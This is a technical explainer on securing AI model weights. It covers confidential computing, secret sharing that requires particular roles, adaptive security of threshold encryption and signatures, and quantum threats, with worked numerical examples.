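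*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that Nvidia's confidential mode restricts access to GPU memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, on both the Hopper and the newer Blackwell generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about Hopper's H100 but says that Blackwell's B100 adds memory encryption. The difference matters most if an attacker can probe the memory inside the GPU package. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Nvidia's threat model excludes this attack. Even with encrypted memory, the computing cores need the weights unencrypted.

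In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues ask for accelerators that decrypt data only inside the chip and have tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted. They also want the accelerator to control access to its own memory, whereas Blackwell relies on a confidential CPU for this. They warn that such features take years to develop, so developers have to approach manufacturers early.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks work on AI security by importance, drawing on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. It places confidential computing fourth and describes it as a way to protect weights that a machine must decrypt to use, but lists key management at scale among the possible obstacles to deployment.

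A secure weight module ranked eighth. This proposed device would store the weights and run the model inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. Users could send inputs and receive outputs, but no command would release the weights. Gekker and colleagues argue that this would leave much less to attack than a confidential processor, which depends on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if compromised.

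A secure weight module would be much harder to build than a hardware security module, because it would have to contain something close to a full GPU. FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic modules, wasn't explicitly designed to address nation-state attackers. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance against such attackers, and expect a complete module to be several years away. A secure weight module also wouldn't stop somebody from training an imitation on the model's outputs.

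The module would still need a file key. Gekker and colleagues say that developers must decide early who creates, holds and replaces such keys. With confidential processors, the hardware manufacturer manages the keys by default. A developer could instead have key-share holders encrypt their partial decryptions to the module's transport key, so neither the manufacturer nor any single employee could unlock a model alone. The manufacturer could still betray the developer by building a flawed module or approving a fake one.

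Multiparty computation is the exception to the need for plain weights, because it lets several parties run a model on shares of its weights. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a three-party system called PUMA took about five minutes to generate each token (a word or part of one) with a 7-billion-parameter model, even assuming that every party followed the protocol.

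## How can a key require particular roles and not only a number of people?

A 3-of-5 rule treats all holders alike, but a developer may also care who takes part. The SL5 draft, for example, calls for at least one vetted custodian to approve any operation on weights. An approval workflow can check this in software. The shares themselves can also enforce it if the dealer gives different kinds of share to people in different roles.

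A key's access structure is the list of groups that may use it. Secret sharing can enforce only monotone access structures, in which adding a person to an authorised group never removes its authority. This is because the original members can ignore the new person's share and recover the key as before. Shares can enforce "two people, at least one of them a custodian", but not "two people, unless one of them is under investigation".

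### Two people, at least one of them a custodian

To build the custodian rule for the secret 17, the dealer can use the line f(x) = 17 + 8x modulo 31. Custodians get points on the line, f(1) = 25 and f(2) = 2. Every engineer gets the slope, 8. The following groups can recover the secret:

- Custodian 1 and an engineer compute 25 − 8 = 17.
- Custodian 2 and an engineer compute 2 − 2 × 8 = −14, which is 17 modulo 31.
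- The two custodians subtract 25 from 2 to get the slope, −23 = 8, and then compute 25 − 8 = 17.

Without a custodian, the engineers know only the slope, which the dealer drew at random. A line with slope 8 can have any of the 31 values at zero, so the engineers learn nothing about the secret, however many of them cooperate. A single custodian knows one point on the line, as in an ordinary 2-of-n scheme, and also learns nothing about the secret.

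The drawback is that all engineers have the same share. If 50 engineers keep a copy, a dishonest custodian has to steal only one, and nobody can tell afterwards whose copy it was. To avoid this, the dealer can give each engineer a different random number as a share, and give every custodian the secret minus each of those numbers. Each custodian then stores 50 differences, plus an ordinary share to use with another custodian. For a 256-bit key, this takes only about 1.6 KB.

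### Ranks

*Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing* (Tassa, 2007) extended this idea to larger groups and more ranks. Its example is a bank transfer that needs three employees, at least one of them a department manager. Senior holders get values of a polynomial, and junior holders get values of its derivative, or slope.

Suppose a weight key needs three people, including at least one custodian. The dealer can use the polynomial 17 + 8x + 3x², whose derivative is 8 + 6x. Custodians 1 and 2 get the polynomial's values at their points, 28 and 14. Engineers 3, 4 and 5 get the derivative's values at theirs, 26, 1 and 7. If custodian 1 works with engineers 3 and 4, they recover the secret as follows:

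1. The engineers' shares differ by 1 − 26 = −25, which is 6 modulo 31. This is twice the last coefficient, so that coefficient is 3.
2. Engineer 3's share is the middle coefficient plus 6 × 3, so the middle coefficient is 26 − 18 = 8.
3. Custodian 1's share is the sum of all three coefficients, so the secret is 28 − 8 − 3 = 17.

With more ranks, the dealer uses higher derivatives. In another of Tassa's examples, a group needs seven people, at least four of them from the top two ranks and at least two from the top rank. The dealer uses a polynomial of degree 6 and gives the top rank values of the polynomial itself, the middle rank values of its second derivative, and the bottom rank values of its fourth derivative.

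Recovering a polynomial from a mixture of its values and derivatives is called Birkhoff interpolation, and it doesn't always work. Pólya's condition is necessary: for every order d up to the highest in use, the group must have at least d + 1 shares of order d or lower, counting the polynomial's own values as order 0. In Tassa's scheme, a group meets this condition if and only if it is authorised. Meeting it doesn't guarantee recovery, which also depends on the points assigned to the holders.

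For instance, suppose an engineer has the point 17. Modulo 31, this is midway between custodians 1 and 2, because 2 × 17 = 34 ≡ 3 = 1 + 2. A parabola's slope midway between two points equals the slope of the line through them. The custodians can already compute that slope from their own shares, so the engineer's share adds nothing and the three of them can't recover the key.

A bad choice of points can also let too few people open the file. An engineer at point 1 would get the share 14. Custodian 2, whose share is also 14, could then compute 14 − 2 × 14 = −14, which is 17 modulo 31, the secret. This works because the engineer's point is midway between the custodian's point and zero, where the secret is. *MULTISS* (2025), a French-language proposal for long-term storage, describes Tassa's method with managers and employees both numbered from 1. With that numbering, a threshold of three and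 arithmetic modulo a prime, manager 2 and employee 1 can recover the secret without a third person.

Tassa's simplest remedy is to assign lower numbers to higher ranks and use a large enough prime. For groups of three, the prime must be more than twice the largest number. An engineer's point then can't lie midway between two custodians' points, or between a custodian's point and zero. The dealer can leave some low numbers free for future custodians. The largest usable number falls as groups grow. For groups of eight, it is 38 with a 128-bit key and, by the same formula, above 2,600 with a 256-bit key. Choosing points at random also works with overwhelming probability.

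The three-person rule doesn't work in programs that share a key byte by byte in GF(2⁸). In that field 1 + 1 = 0, so the derivative of 3x² is zero and all the engineers would get the same share. The two-person custodian rule still works there.

In Tassa's schemes, each share is as long as the secret. Traverso, Demirel and Buchmann say in *Performing Computations on Hierarchically Shared Secrets* that these schemes perform as well as Shamir's. Newer designs, such as those in *Asymptotically Ideal Conjunctive Hierarchical Secret Sharing Scheme Based on CRT* (2026) and *Asymptotically ideal Disjunctive Hierarchical Secret Sharing Scheme with an Explicit Construction* (2026), use one-way functions, so their secrecy is presumably computational. Accepting this weaker secrecy seems unnecessary for a handful of holders.

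In an older kind of hierarchy, junior staff can replace senior staff entirely. Simmons considered a bank where any two vice presidents, any three senior tellers, or one vice president and two tellers could authorise a transfer. Such a rule might suit routine access to a small model, but it doesn't satisfy the SL5 requirement because three tellers can act without a vice president.

### Teams

A developer may instead require two people from security and two from research, so that neither team can decrypt the weights alone. Brickell studied such compartmented rules in the late 1980s, as did Simmons in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*.

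The dealer can split the secret into two random numbers that add up to it, such as 17 = 5 + 12, then share the 5 among the security staff and the 12 among the researchers, each with a threshold of two. Recovering the secret then takes two people from each group, and even ten security staff can't do it without the researchers. Ghodosi, Pieprzyk and Safavi-Naini, in *Secret sharing in multilevel and compartmented groups*, likewise use Shamir's scheme to recover partial secrets, then combine these into the full secret.

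If the rule also requires five people in total, the dealer can split the secret into three parts and share the third part among everyone with a threshold of five. Each holder then stores two numbers. Brickell proved that one number per holder is enough, but his dealer might have to check an enormous number of matrices first. *Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation* (Tassa and Dyn, 2009) avoids those checks with a polynomial in two variables. Each team's points lie on a separate line in the plane, and randomly chosen points almost always work.

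Tassa and Dyn also allow upper limits. For example, a rule might require four people but count no more than two from any team. Two security staff and two researchers could then open the file, but five security staff and one researcher couldn't. The rule is still monotone, because adding people to a group that can open the file never stops it from doing so.

### Any monotone rule

In 1987 Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed how to build a perfect scheme for any monotone rule. The dealer lists the largest groups that must not recover the secret and draws a random number for each, so that the numbers add up to the secret. Everyone outside a group gets that group's number. A group therefore has all the numbers if and only if it is authorised. Shamir's cabinet with 462 locks works the same way.

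With two custodians, the custodian rule has three such groups: all the engineers together, custodian 1 alone and custodian 2 alone. The dealer therefore needs only three numbers. Both custodians get the first, custodian 2 and the engineers get the second, and custodian 1 and the engineers get the third. But in the worst case, the amount each holder stores grows exponentially with the number of holders.

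*Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) describes a method that often needs far fewer numbers. The dealer writes the rule as a formula with AND and OR, then works from the outermost operator inward. The dealer gives each branch of an OR the same value, and at an AND splits the value into random parts that add up to it, one for each branch.

Take the rule "(A and B) or (C and D)", where A and B might work for the developer, and C and D for an outside escrow company. To share the secret 17 modulo 31:

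1. The OR passes 17 to both branches.
2. For "A and B", the dealer draws 20 for A and gives B the difference, 17 − 20 = 28.
3. For "C and D", the dealer draws a new random number, 9, for C and gives D the difference, 8.

Working modulo 31, A and B recover the secret by computing 20 + 28 = 17, and C and D recover it by computing 9 + 8 = 17. A and D get 20 + 8 = 28 and learn nothing about the secret, because the dealer drew A's 20 and C's 9 independently. If the dealer had reused the 20 for C, D's share would have been 28, and A and D could have recovered the secret.

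A holder gets one number for each time they appear in the formula, so the wording affects how many numbers they get. "(A and B) or (A and C)" gives A two numbers, while the equivalent "A and (B or C)" gives A one. A formula can also contain thresholds, such as "A and any two of these five engineers", which the dealer handles with Shamir's scheme.

The methods above are all linear, meaning that each share is a sum of fixed multiples of the secret and the dealer's random numbers. In the line example, custodian 1's share is 1 × 17 + 1 × 8, so its multipliers are (1, 1). Custodian 2's are (1, 2) and an engineer's are (0, 1). A group can recover the secret exactly when it can combine its multipliers into (1, 0), which stands for the secret alone. Custodian 1 and an engineer can do this by subtraction, but engineers alone cannot, because no multiple of (0, 1) gives (1, 0).

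If a group can't combine its multipliers to get (1, 0), its shares are compatible with every secret. For example, raising the secret by 1 and lowering the slope by 1 leaves custodian 1's share at 25. A table of such multipliers, with one row per share and each row assigned to a holder, is called a monotone span program. Karchmer and Wigderson introduced it to study computation.

### Weighted votes and overlapping roles

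Shamir suggested giving senior people more shares. With a threshold of four, a custodian might get three shares and an engineer one. A custodian and an engineer could open the file together, but so could four engineers.

Giving senior people more shares than junior people can force a senior person to take part if the number of junior people is fixed. For example, a developer with exactly five engineers could give each engineer one share and each custodian five, and set the threshold at six. The engineers would hold only five shares together, so they would need a custodian. Tassa objects that enough junior people can always replace a senior person, which is true if the number of junior people can grow. A sixth engineer with one share would let the engineers reach the threshold without a custodian.

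Assigning weights to people cannot enforce the three-person rule once there are two custodians and four engineers. The four engineers' combined weight must be below the threshold, so at least one pair of them has less than half the threshold. Each custodian must be able to open the file with that pair, so each custodian's weight must be more than half the threshold. The two custodians could then open the file without a third person. Benaloh and Leichter use a similar argument to show that no weights can produce "(A and B) or (C and D)".

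Giving some custodians more shares than others also makes them better targets, because a thief who robs one of them gets several shares at once. Keeping the shares on separate devices makes theft harder, but someone who bribes the custodian still gets them all.

Someone who is both a custodian and an engineer has both 25 and 8 and can recover the secret alone. Tassa's definition therefore requires that no one belong to two ranks. Under the rule requiring two security staff and two researchers, someone on both teams would reduce the number of people needed from four to three.

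An engineer who becomes a custodian but keeps a copy of the old share can recover the key alone, despite the two-person rule. The developer should therefore refresh all the shares before the promotion. For example, adding the polynomial 4x changes the custodians' shares to 29 and 10 and the slope to 12. If the promoted engineer then combines the old slope, 8, with the new share, 29, the result is 29 − 8 = 21 instead of the key, 17.

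The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues adapt suggests rotating the people who approve sensitive actions, to make collusion harder. If approvers hold key shares, each rotation requires another refresh of the shares. An approval workflow only needs a change to its list of approvers, but whoever controls that list can add an accomplice.

### How long shares can get

Some rules need at least one share longer than the secret. Benaloh and Leichter proved this for "(A and B) or (B and C) or (C and D)". If every share were only as long as the secret, A's share would determine C's. A and D could then recover the secret together, which the rule forbids.

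Nobody knows how long shares must be for the rules that need the longest ones. For about 30 years, the best general method for n holders needed shares almost 2ⁿ times as long as the secret. *Breaking the Circuit-Size Barrier in Secret Sharing* (Liu and Vaikuntanathan, 2018) reduced this factor to about 2^(0.994n), and *Secret-Sharing Schemes for General and Uniform Access Structures* (Applebaum, Beimel and colleagues, 2019) reduced it to about 2^(0.892n). The best bound cited in *Secret Sharing on Superconcentrator* (2023) is 2^(0.585n).

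The proven minimum is far lower. Csirmaz showed in the 1990s that the total length of the shares must grow at least as fast as n²/log n for some rules. *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling* removes the logarithm with a family of rules for which the shares together must be at least n²/9 + 2n/3 times as long as the secret, and one share at least n/6 + 1/2 times as long. With 30 holders, these minimums are 120 times the secret's length in total and 5.5 times for one share, whereas 2^(0.585n) is about 190,000.

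The paper is an August 2026 preprint. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol constructed the main argument, and the author reports checking the proof line by line. Proofs of this kind can't close the gap, because the standard information inequalities they use can't establish a minimum that grows faster than n². For linear schemes, researchers have proved that some rules require exponentially long shares.

These limits don't matter when a few holders share a 32-byte key. With five holders, the method of Ito, Saito and Nishizeki needs at most ten numbers for any rule, and each holder stores at most six of them, or 192 bytes. With ten holders, it needs at most 252 numbers, and each holder stores at most 126 of them, or about 4 KB.

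### Roles in threshold decryption

Linear schemes also work with threshold ElGamal, because the combiner can add and subtract shares in the exponent by multiplying and dividing partial decryptions. In the earlier example, the private key was 7, the polynomial was 7 + 3z, the ciphertext was (16, 8), and the mask was 18. Under the custodian rule, custodian 1 has the share 10 and every engineer has the slope, 3. Custodian 1 returns 16¹⁰ = 13, an engineer returns 16³ = 2, and the combiner computes 13/2 = 18 modulo 23. Nobody has assembled the private key, and engineers alone still can't decrypt.

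Feldman's checks also work when a key requires particular roles, as Benaloh and Leichter point out. For example, an engineer raises 2 to the power 3 and compares the result, 8, with the dealer's commitment to the slope. Because the shares are linear, Pedersen's key generation protocol also works if every party shares its contribution under the same rule.

Formulas that contain only AND and OR are convenient for RSA because recovery only adds shares, without the fractions that complicate Shamir's scheme there. The general schemes with the shortest known shares aren't linear, so recovery may require multiplying shares, which a combiner can't feasibly do when it has them only as exponents.

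For a symmetric wrapping key, the developer can apply the custodian rule to the replicated keys that DiSE uses. Three independent keys replace the three numbers in the method of Ito, Saito and Nishizeki, and each holder evaluates the pseudorandom function under the keys they have. A custodian and an engineer together have all three keys, but engineers without a custodian lack the one that only custodians hold.

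## Does it matter when an attacker chooses which holders to corrupt?

Suppose an intruder watches the holders of a 3-of-5 wrapping key for a month, reading the public key, the verification keys and a few hundred partial decryptions, before deciding to bribe holders 2 and 5. Shoup and Gennaro's proof for TDH2 doesn't cover this attack, because the proof assumes that the attacker chooses which holders to corrupt before the keys exist.

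A static attacker must choose which holders to corrupt before receiving the public key, while an adaptive attacker can choose at any time, using everything seen so far. Libert and Yung, in *Non-Interactive CCA-Secure Threshold Cryptosystems with Adaptive Security*, keep Shoup and Gennaro's definition of chosen-ciphertext security but let the attacker receive the public key and every holder's verification key before corrupting anyone. The attacker then corrupts holders one at a time, up to t − 1 in all, and can choose each one after seeing partial decryptions or even the ciphertext whose message they have to guess.

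A static proof still covers the corruption of any t − 1 holders, including those with the largest debts or the oldest software. It excludes only attackers whose choice of holders depends on the scheme's own keys and messages.

The timing of the attacker's choice can make a big difference. Suppose a dealer picks 20 of 100 holders at random, splits the key among them by additive sharing, and publishes their names. An attacker who can corrupt 20 holders but must choose them beforehand has about a 1 in 5 × 10²⁰ chance of picking the right ones. An attacker who can wait until the names are published can corrupt those 20 holders and recover the key.

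With plain Shamir sharing, the order in which an attacker corrupts holders doesn't matter. Fewer than t shares are random numbers unrelated to the secret, so a stolen share doesn't help the attacker decide which holder to corrupt next. The difficulty arises when public values also depend on the shares.

### Why a static proof breaks

A security proof for a threshold scheme usually describes a program, called a simulator, that would use a successful attacker to break the ordinary, undivided scheme. The simulator receives the public key but not the private key, and must imitate the holders well enough that the attacker behaves as it would with the real ones.

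This works with a static attacker. In the 2-of-3 example modulo 23, suppose the simulator receives the public key 13 and the attacker has named holder 1. The simulator then does the following:

1. It draws a random share for holder 1, say 10, which gives the verification key 2¹⁰ = 12.
2. It calculates the second Feldman commitment as 12/13 = 8, so that holder 1's share passes the check.
3. It calculates the other two verification keys from the commitments: 13 × 8² = 4 for holder 2 and 13 × 8³ = 9 for holder 3.

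A real dealer would have published the same values for the polynomial 7 + 3z, but the simulator knows neither the 7 nor the 3. It can also imitate holder 2's partial decryptions. For the ciphertext (16, 8), the mask is 18 and holder 1's partial decryption is 13, so holder 2's must be 13²/18 = 3. (In the proof for TDH2, the simulator gets the mask from the specially chosen second group element.)

Now suppose an adaptive attacker reads the verification keys and then asks for holder 2's share. The simulator has already published 4, so it must find the exponent that turns the base 2 into 4. In a large group, that means computing a discrete logarithm. The simulator couldn't have prepared both shares in advance either, because the shares 10 and 2 together give the private key, 7. Jarecki and Lysyanskaya (2000) explain in *Adaptively Secure Threshold Cryptography* that published partial decryptions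 cause the same problem, since each one also fixes a share.

None of this helps a real attacker find the key. It only means that the static proof doesn't apply.

### Guessing the victims

The simplest repair is for the simulator to guess at the start which t − 1 holders the attacker will corrupt, and give up if the attacker asks for any other share. The guess does not affect anything the attacker sees. A 3-of-5 scheme has ten possible pairs of holders, so the guess is right at least one time in ten. An adaptive attacker can therefore be at most ten times as successful as the best static one.

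Cryptographers measure such losses in bits. A scheme with 128-bit security takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, and a tenfold loss reduces the proven level by about three bits:

| Arrangement | Possible sets of t − 1 victims | Loss | What is left of 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 10 | 3 bits | 125 bits |
| 5-of-9 | 126 | 7 bits | 121 bits |
| 11-of-21 | 352,716 | 18 bits | 110 bits |
| 16-of-31 | 300 million | 28 bits | 100 bits |
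| 51-of-100 | 10²⁹ | 96 bits | 32 bits |

For a board of five custodians, a static proof is in practice about as good as an adaptive one. For a network of 100 servers, guessing which servers the attacker will corrupt leaves the proof with only 32 bits of security, which is worthless because a laptop can take 2³² steps in seconds. Canetti, Gennaro and colleagues (1999), in *Adaptive Security for Threshold Cryptosystems*, reject such guessing because the number of possible sets grows exponentially. With 100 holders, a larger elliptic-curve group could still make up for the loss, since curves of about 448 bits offer roughly 224-bit security, which leaves about 128 bits. But with 1,000 holders, 500 of them corrupted, the loss is about 995 bits.

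No argument can avoid this loss for every scheme, because when the dealer publishes the names of 20 holders out of 100, the adaptive attacker is 5 × 10²⁰ times as likely to succeed as the static one.

The guessing argument works only if the simulator runs the guessed holders honestly until the attacker takes them over, because the attacker then sees everything on their machines, including old random numbers. This is easy with TDH2, where holders only answer requests. Security must also be defined as a game that the attacker wins or loses. Some stricter definitions, meant for protocols that run inside larger ones, require a simulator that practically always succeeds, so one that succeeds one time in ten doesn't qualify.

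Finally, the attacker may corrupt at most t − 1 holders in total. A mobile attacker loses access to some holders and breaks into others over time, so it might eventually collect t shares without ever controlling t holders at once. Refreshing the shares prevents this, because old shares can't be combined with new ones. But a simulator that guesses the corrupted holders in advance then needs a new guess for each period, and the security losses multiply. For a 3-of-5 key, the loss over twelve periods is a factor of 10¹², or about 40 bits.

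### Erasing secrets

Canetti and colleagues avoided the loss altogether. They designed adaptively secure protocols for key generation and for DSS signatures, a US standard, and showed how to adapt existing RSA schemes.

One of their tools is erasure. If a holder deletes a secret number before publishing a value computed from it, an attacker who arrives later can't see the number, so the simulator never has to produce it. This works only if the holder no longer needs the number.

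For numbers that a party still needs, the simulator keeps complete and consistent records for every honest party except one, chosen at random. In the key generation example, the three parties contributed 4, 9 and 5 and published 16, 6 and 9, whose product is the public key, 13. A simulator that must produce this public key can draw the 4 and the 9 itself. It then publishes 13/(16 × 6) = 9 for party 3 without using the 5, and fakes party 3's proof of knowledge.

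If the attacker corrupts party 3, the simulator rewinds the attacker to an earlier point and tries again with a different inconsistent party. It can do this because the attacker in the proof is also a program. Fewer than half the parties are corrupt and the attacker can't tell which party is inconsistent, so the simulator rewinds at most once on average.

This works only if the parties do not reveal too much. In the repaired protocol by Gennaro and colleagues, each party publishes Feldman commitments to its whole polynomial, so the simulator can produce consistent records for only t − 1 parties, and an adaptive attacker will almost certainly ask for another party's records. In the protocol by Canetti and colleagues, each party publishes only g raised to its contribution, and Pedersen's commitments hide the shares.

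The number of message rounds doesn't grow with the number of parties, and Canetti and colleagues describe the added overhead as small. All parties answer one jointly generated challenge instead of each proving separately to every other party. But according to Libert and Yung's *Adaptively Secure Non-Interactive Threshold Cryptosystems*, the RSA version requires all servers to refresh their shares after every operation. If one server is missing, the others can't finish, so the scheme is effectively n-of-n.

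The proof also requires honest holders to erase data reliably, which Jarecki and Lysyanskaya consider hard in practice, partly because of backups and swap files. A weight-key holder who backs up their server every night could break this assumption without knowing it.

### Keeping the records

Jarecki and Lysyanskaya removed the need for erasure by having the simulator choose the inconsistent holder once, at the start. The simulation fails if the attacker ever corrupts that holder, which happens at most half the time. The simulator has to guess only one holder who stays honest, rather than the whole set of corrupted holders, so the proof loses only one bit of security whether there are five holders or 1,000.

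This requires dividing the key differently. Each holder has an additive share and backs it up among the others with Shamir's scheme. In a simple ElGamal version, every holder raises the first part of the ciphertext to its additive share, and the combiner multiplies the results. If a holder fails to answer correctly, the others publicly reconstruct that holder's share. The system keeps running, but this method suits holders who are nearly always online, because every absence exposes a share.

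Encrypted messages between holders are also a problem, because a ciphertext the simulator has already sent must decrypt to something sensible if the attacker later corrupts the recipient. Jarecki and Lysyanskaya therefore gave each recipient a private key of two numbers, x and y, with the public key gˣ × hʸ. Many pairs fit the same public key, so the simulator can send a meaningless ciphertext and later pick a pair that decrypts it to the required message.

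They applied these methods to the Cramer–Shoup system, a relative of ElGamal that resists chosen-ciphertext attacks without treating a hash function as perfectly random. The main assumption is decisional Diffie–Hellman. The holders need a broadcast channel and must exchange several rounds of messages for each decryption, whereas TDH2 needs one request and one reply.

Jarecki and Lysyanskaya also designed a version that uses erasure but can safely run many decryptions at once, a case that the proofs by Canetti and colleagues didn't cover. Each holder proves that its result is correct while the result and the proof are still hidden in commitments. The holder then deletes the secret and opens the commitments. The simulator never has an inconsistent holder, so it never has to rewind.

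### One request and one reply

Libert and Yung combined adaptive security, protection against chosen-ciphertext attacks and decryption without messages between holders. Their first such scheme, from 2011, used groups whose size is the product of three primes. Their later framework also works in groups of prime size, which are faster and easier to combine with distributed key generation.

In the later framework, the simulator has every share and can reveal any of them, because several private keys fit the same public key. A simplified version can reuse the example of Pedersen's commitments modulo 23, where g = 2 and h = 3. The pairs (7, 4) and (1, 2), which both give 18, are now private keys, and 18 is their public key. To encrypt a message, a sender picks a random exponent r, publishes gʳ and hʳ, and uses the public key raised to r as the mask.

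With r = 2, the published values are 4 and 9, and the mask is 18² = 2. Either private key recovers it, since 4⁷ × 9⁴ and 4¹ × 9² are both 2. Now suppose somebody raises g to the power 2 but h to the power 3, which gives 4 and 4. From these values, the private key (7, 4) gives 1, while (1, 2) gives 18.

In the proof, the simulator gives the attacker a malformed ciphertext of this kind, which the attacker can't feasibly tell from a proper one. The ciphertext's mask depends on which private key the simulator drew. The public values and t − 1 shares don't reveal which key that was, so the message stays hidden even though the simulator knows the whole key.

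Partial decryptions of other malformed ciphertexts would reveal the private key. Each sender therefore attaches a proof, as in TDH2, and holders check it before partially decrypting. The check uses pairings, which are functions that let anyone test certain relations between hidden exponents.

The version based on the decision linear assumption, a relative of decisional Diffie–Hellman, adds 1,280 bytes to a message. Encryption takes 19 exponentiations, and checking a ciphertext takes 12 pairings. A version based on another Diffie–Hellman assumption needs only six pairings. This overhead is trivial for a wrapped file key.

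| | What must be hard | Is erasure needed? | Messages per operation | Loss in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDH2 with guessing | Decisional Diffie–Hellman, with a hash that behaves randomly | No | One request and one reply per holder | 3 bits for 3-of-5, 96 bits for 51-of-100 |
| Canetti and colleagues (signatures) | Forging signatures in the undivided scheme | Yes | Several rounds between holders | Almost none |
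| Jarecki and Lysyanskaya, without erasure | Decisional Diffie–Hellman | No | Several rounds between holders | About one bit |
| Libert and Yung, prime-size groups | Decision linear or a similar problem | No | One request and one reply per holder | Small, whatever the number of holders |

All four rely on problems that a large quantum computer could solve. *Adaptively CCA-Secure Threshold Decryption from Lattices with Polynomial Modulus* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes lattice schemes for a limited number of decryptions.

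For five custodians, TDH2 with the guessing argument seems good enough. Libert and Yung's scheme makes more sense for a network of 100 servers, if suitable software exists.

### Recent results on signatures

Most recent work on adaptive security concerns threshold signatures, which a developer might use to sign file headers but not to unwrap keys. *On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites, 2026) reports that a draft of NIST's call for threshold schemes expressed a strong preference for provable adaptive security. Crites warns against treating a missing proof as a security failure, but adds that a real failure could be catastrophic.

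*A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) describes a possible attack on several well-known schemes, including FROST and Sparkle. A Schnorr signature consists of a group element R and a number z. To verify it, anyone can hash the public key X, the message and R to get a challenge c, then check that gᶻ = R·Xᶜ, where g is the group's generator.

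The attacker builds R from the holders' verification keys. In the 2-of-3 example, these are 12, 4 and 9, and the attacker might choose R = 12 × 4 = 2. If the hash of the message then gives the challenge 5, the attacker needs a z for which 2ᶻ = 2 × 13⁵ = 8. This z is the sum of the first two shares and five times the private key. Because the shares lie on a line, it also equals seven times holder 2's share. The attacker corrupts holder 2, learns the share, 2, and calculates z = 7 × 2, which is 3 modulo 11. The forgery passes because 2³ = 8.

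If the challenge had been 1 or 10, the attacker would have needed holder 1 or holder 3. With any of the other eight values, no single holder is enough, and the attacker has to try another R. A static attacker can't choose which holder to corrupt after seeing the challenge.

Each set of victims works for exactly one challenge, so the attack is infeasible against small groups. In a 3-of-5 scheme with 256-bit challenges, at most ten of the about 2²⁵⁶ possible challenges work. In a 51-of-100 scheme, the attacker would need around 2¹⁶⁰ attempts. In a 129-of-256 scheme, perhaps one challenge in 20 works, but the attacker has to find the right set among more than 10⁷⁵, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this. Crites and Stewart relate the search to a problem about Reed–Solomon codes. Similar problems are known to be extremely hard, but those results don't quite cover the numbers used in signatures.

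The attack therefore remains conditional, but Crites and Stewart showed that proving full adaptive security for schemes like Sparkle requires either assuming that this search is hard or changing the design. *Fully Adaptive Schnorr Threshold Signatures* had presented such a proof for Sparkle+, a version of Sparkle, without that assumption.

*On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz et al., 2025) proves FROST adaptively secure without erasure if the attacker corrupts at most half of the t − 1 holders that a static proof allows, which means one holder in a 3-of-5 scheme. This proof needs only the assumptions behind FROST's static proof. The proof for the full t − 1 also uses an idealised model of the group and assumes that a related search problem is hard. The paper proves that the problem is hard for some group sizes and numbers of corrupted holders.

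More generally, Crites reports that for signature schemes whose public values fix each holder's share, a broad class of proofs can't establish adaptive security above the same halfway point from standard problems such as finding discrete logarithms. The result doesn't rule out guessing for small groups. Sparkle+ has a proof against static attackers based on discrete logarithms, and guessing extends it to adaptive attackers at a loss of three bits of security for a 3-of-5 scheme.

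Designers can avoid the obstacle by hiding the shares better. *Glacius*, by Bacho, Das and colleagues, presents a Schnorr scheme with full adaptive security based on decisional Diffie–Hellman. Schemes based on that assumption typically publish Pedersen-style values gˢ × hʳ instead of gˢ. According to Crites, the combiner then usually can't tell who sent a false partial signature unless holders attach extra proofs. Another option is to keep the verification keys secret and mask the partial signatures. *Adaptively-Secure Three Round Threshold Schnorr from DL* (2026) describes a three-round protocol that relies only on discrete logarithms.

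TDH2's verification keys also fix each holder's share, so its proof has the same difficulty with large groups. The attack by Crites and Stewart doesn't carry over directly to decryption, because it exploits the way Schnorr signatures use a hash. TDH2 lacks a proof for large groups, but there is no known attack on it.

The results are better for symmetric wrapping keys. Jarecki and Nazarian (2025) proved adaptive security for a threshold pseudorandom function much like the one in the shared-exponent version of DiSE. Their scheme needs no additional rounds and only slightly more computation than earlier schemes with proofs of static security.

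## Which threshold methods survive a quantum computer?

A large quantum computer would break threshold ElGamal, RSA and Paillier, but not Shamir's scheme. No existing machine is known to be large enough. The threat still matters for weight keys, because a thief can copy a wrapped file key now and unwrap it when such a machine exists.

### What a quantum computer breaks

In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that computes discrete logarithms and factors large numbers by detecting repetition. In the threshold ElGamal example, the public key is 13 and the private key is 7, so 2ᵃ × 13ᵇ stays the same modulo 23 whenever b rises by 1 and a falls by 7. Shor's algorithm can find this pattern without trying every exponent, and the amount by which a falls is the private key. A similar pattern in the powers of a number modulo N reveals the factors of N, where N is an RSA or Paillier modulus.

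A higher threshold doesn't help at all. Longer keys help little, because the work a quantum computer needs to break a key grows only about as fast as the cube of the key's length.

Symmetric ciphers are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, would reduce the search for a 256-bit key from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still infeasible.

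| Method | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|
| Shamir and additive sharing, including shares for particular roles | None |
| AES-256, DiSE with replicated keys, AES on shares | Too small to matter with 256-bit keys |
| Threshold ElGamal (including TDH2), RSA and Paillier | Anyone can calculate the private key from the public key |
| DiSE with a shared exponent | Anyone who has one of the function's values can calculate the exponent |
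| Feldman's commitments | Anyone can calculate the secret |
| Pedersen's commitments | The secret stays hidden, but a dealer can deal inconsistent shares |
| Hash-based commitments, as in PiVer | Too small to matter with long enough hashes |

DiSE with a shared exponent has no public key, so a thief who has only a wrapped file key can't use Shor's algorithm to find the exponent. But every machine that has loaded a model has received one of the function's values, and Shor's algorithm can recover the exponent from that value and its input. In the earlier example, the value at 9 was 4, so the algorithm would find the shared secret, 7, which is the exponent that turns 9 into 4.

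Shamir shares can also be exposed on the way to their holders. Vault's optional PGP encryption typically uses RSA or elliptic curves, as do many network connections. An eavesdropper who records three shares protected this way could later decrypt all three with a quantum computer.

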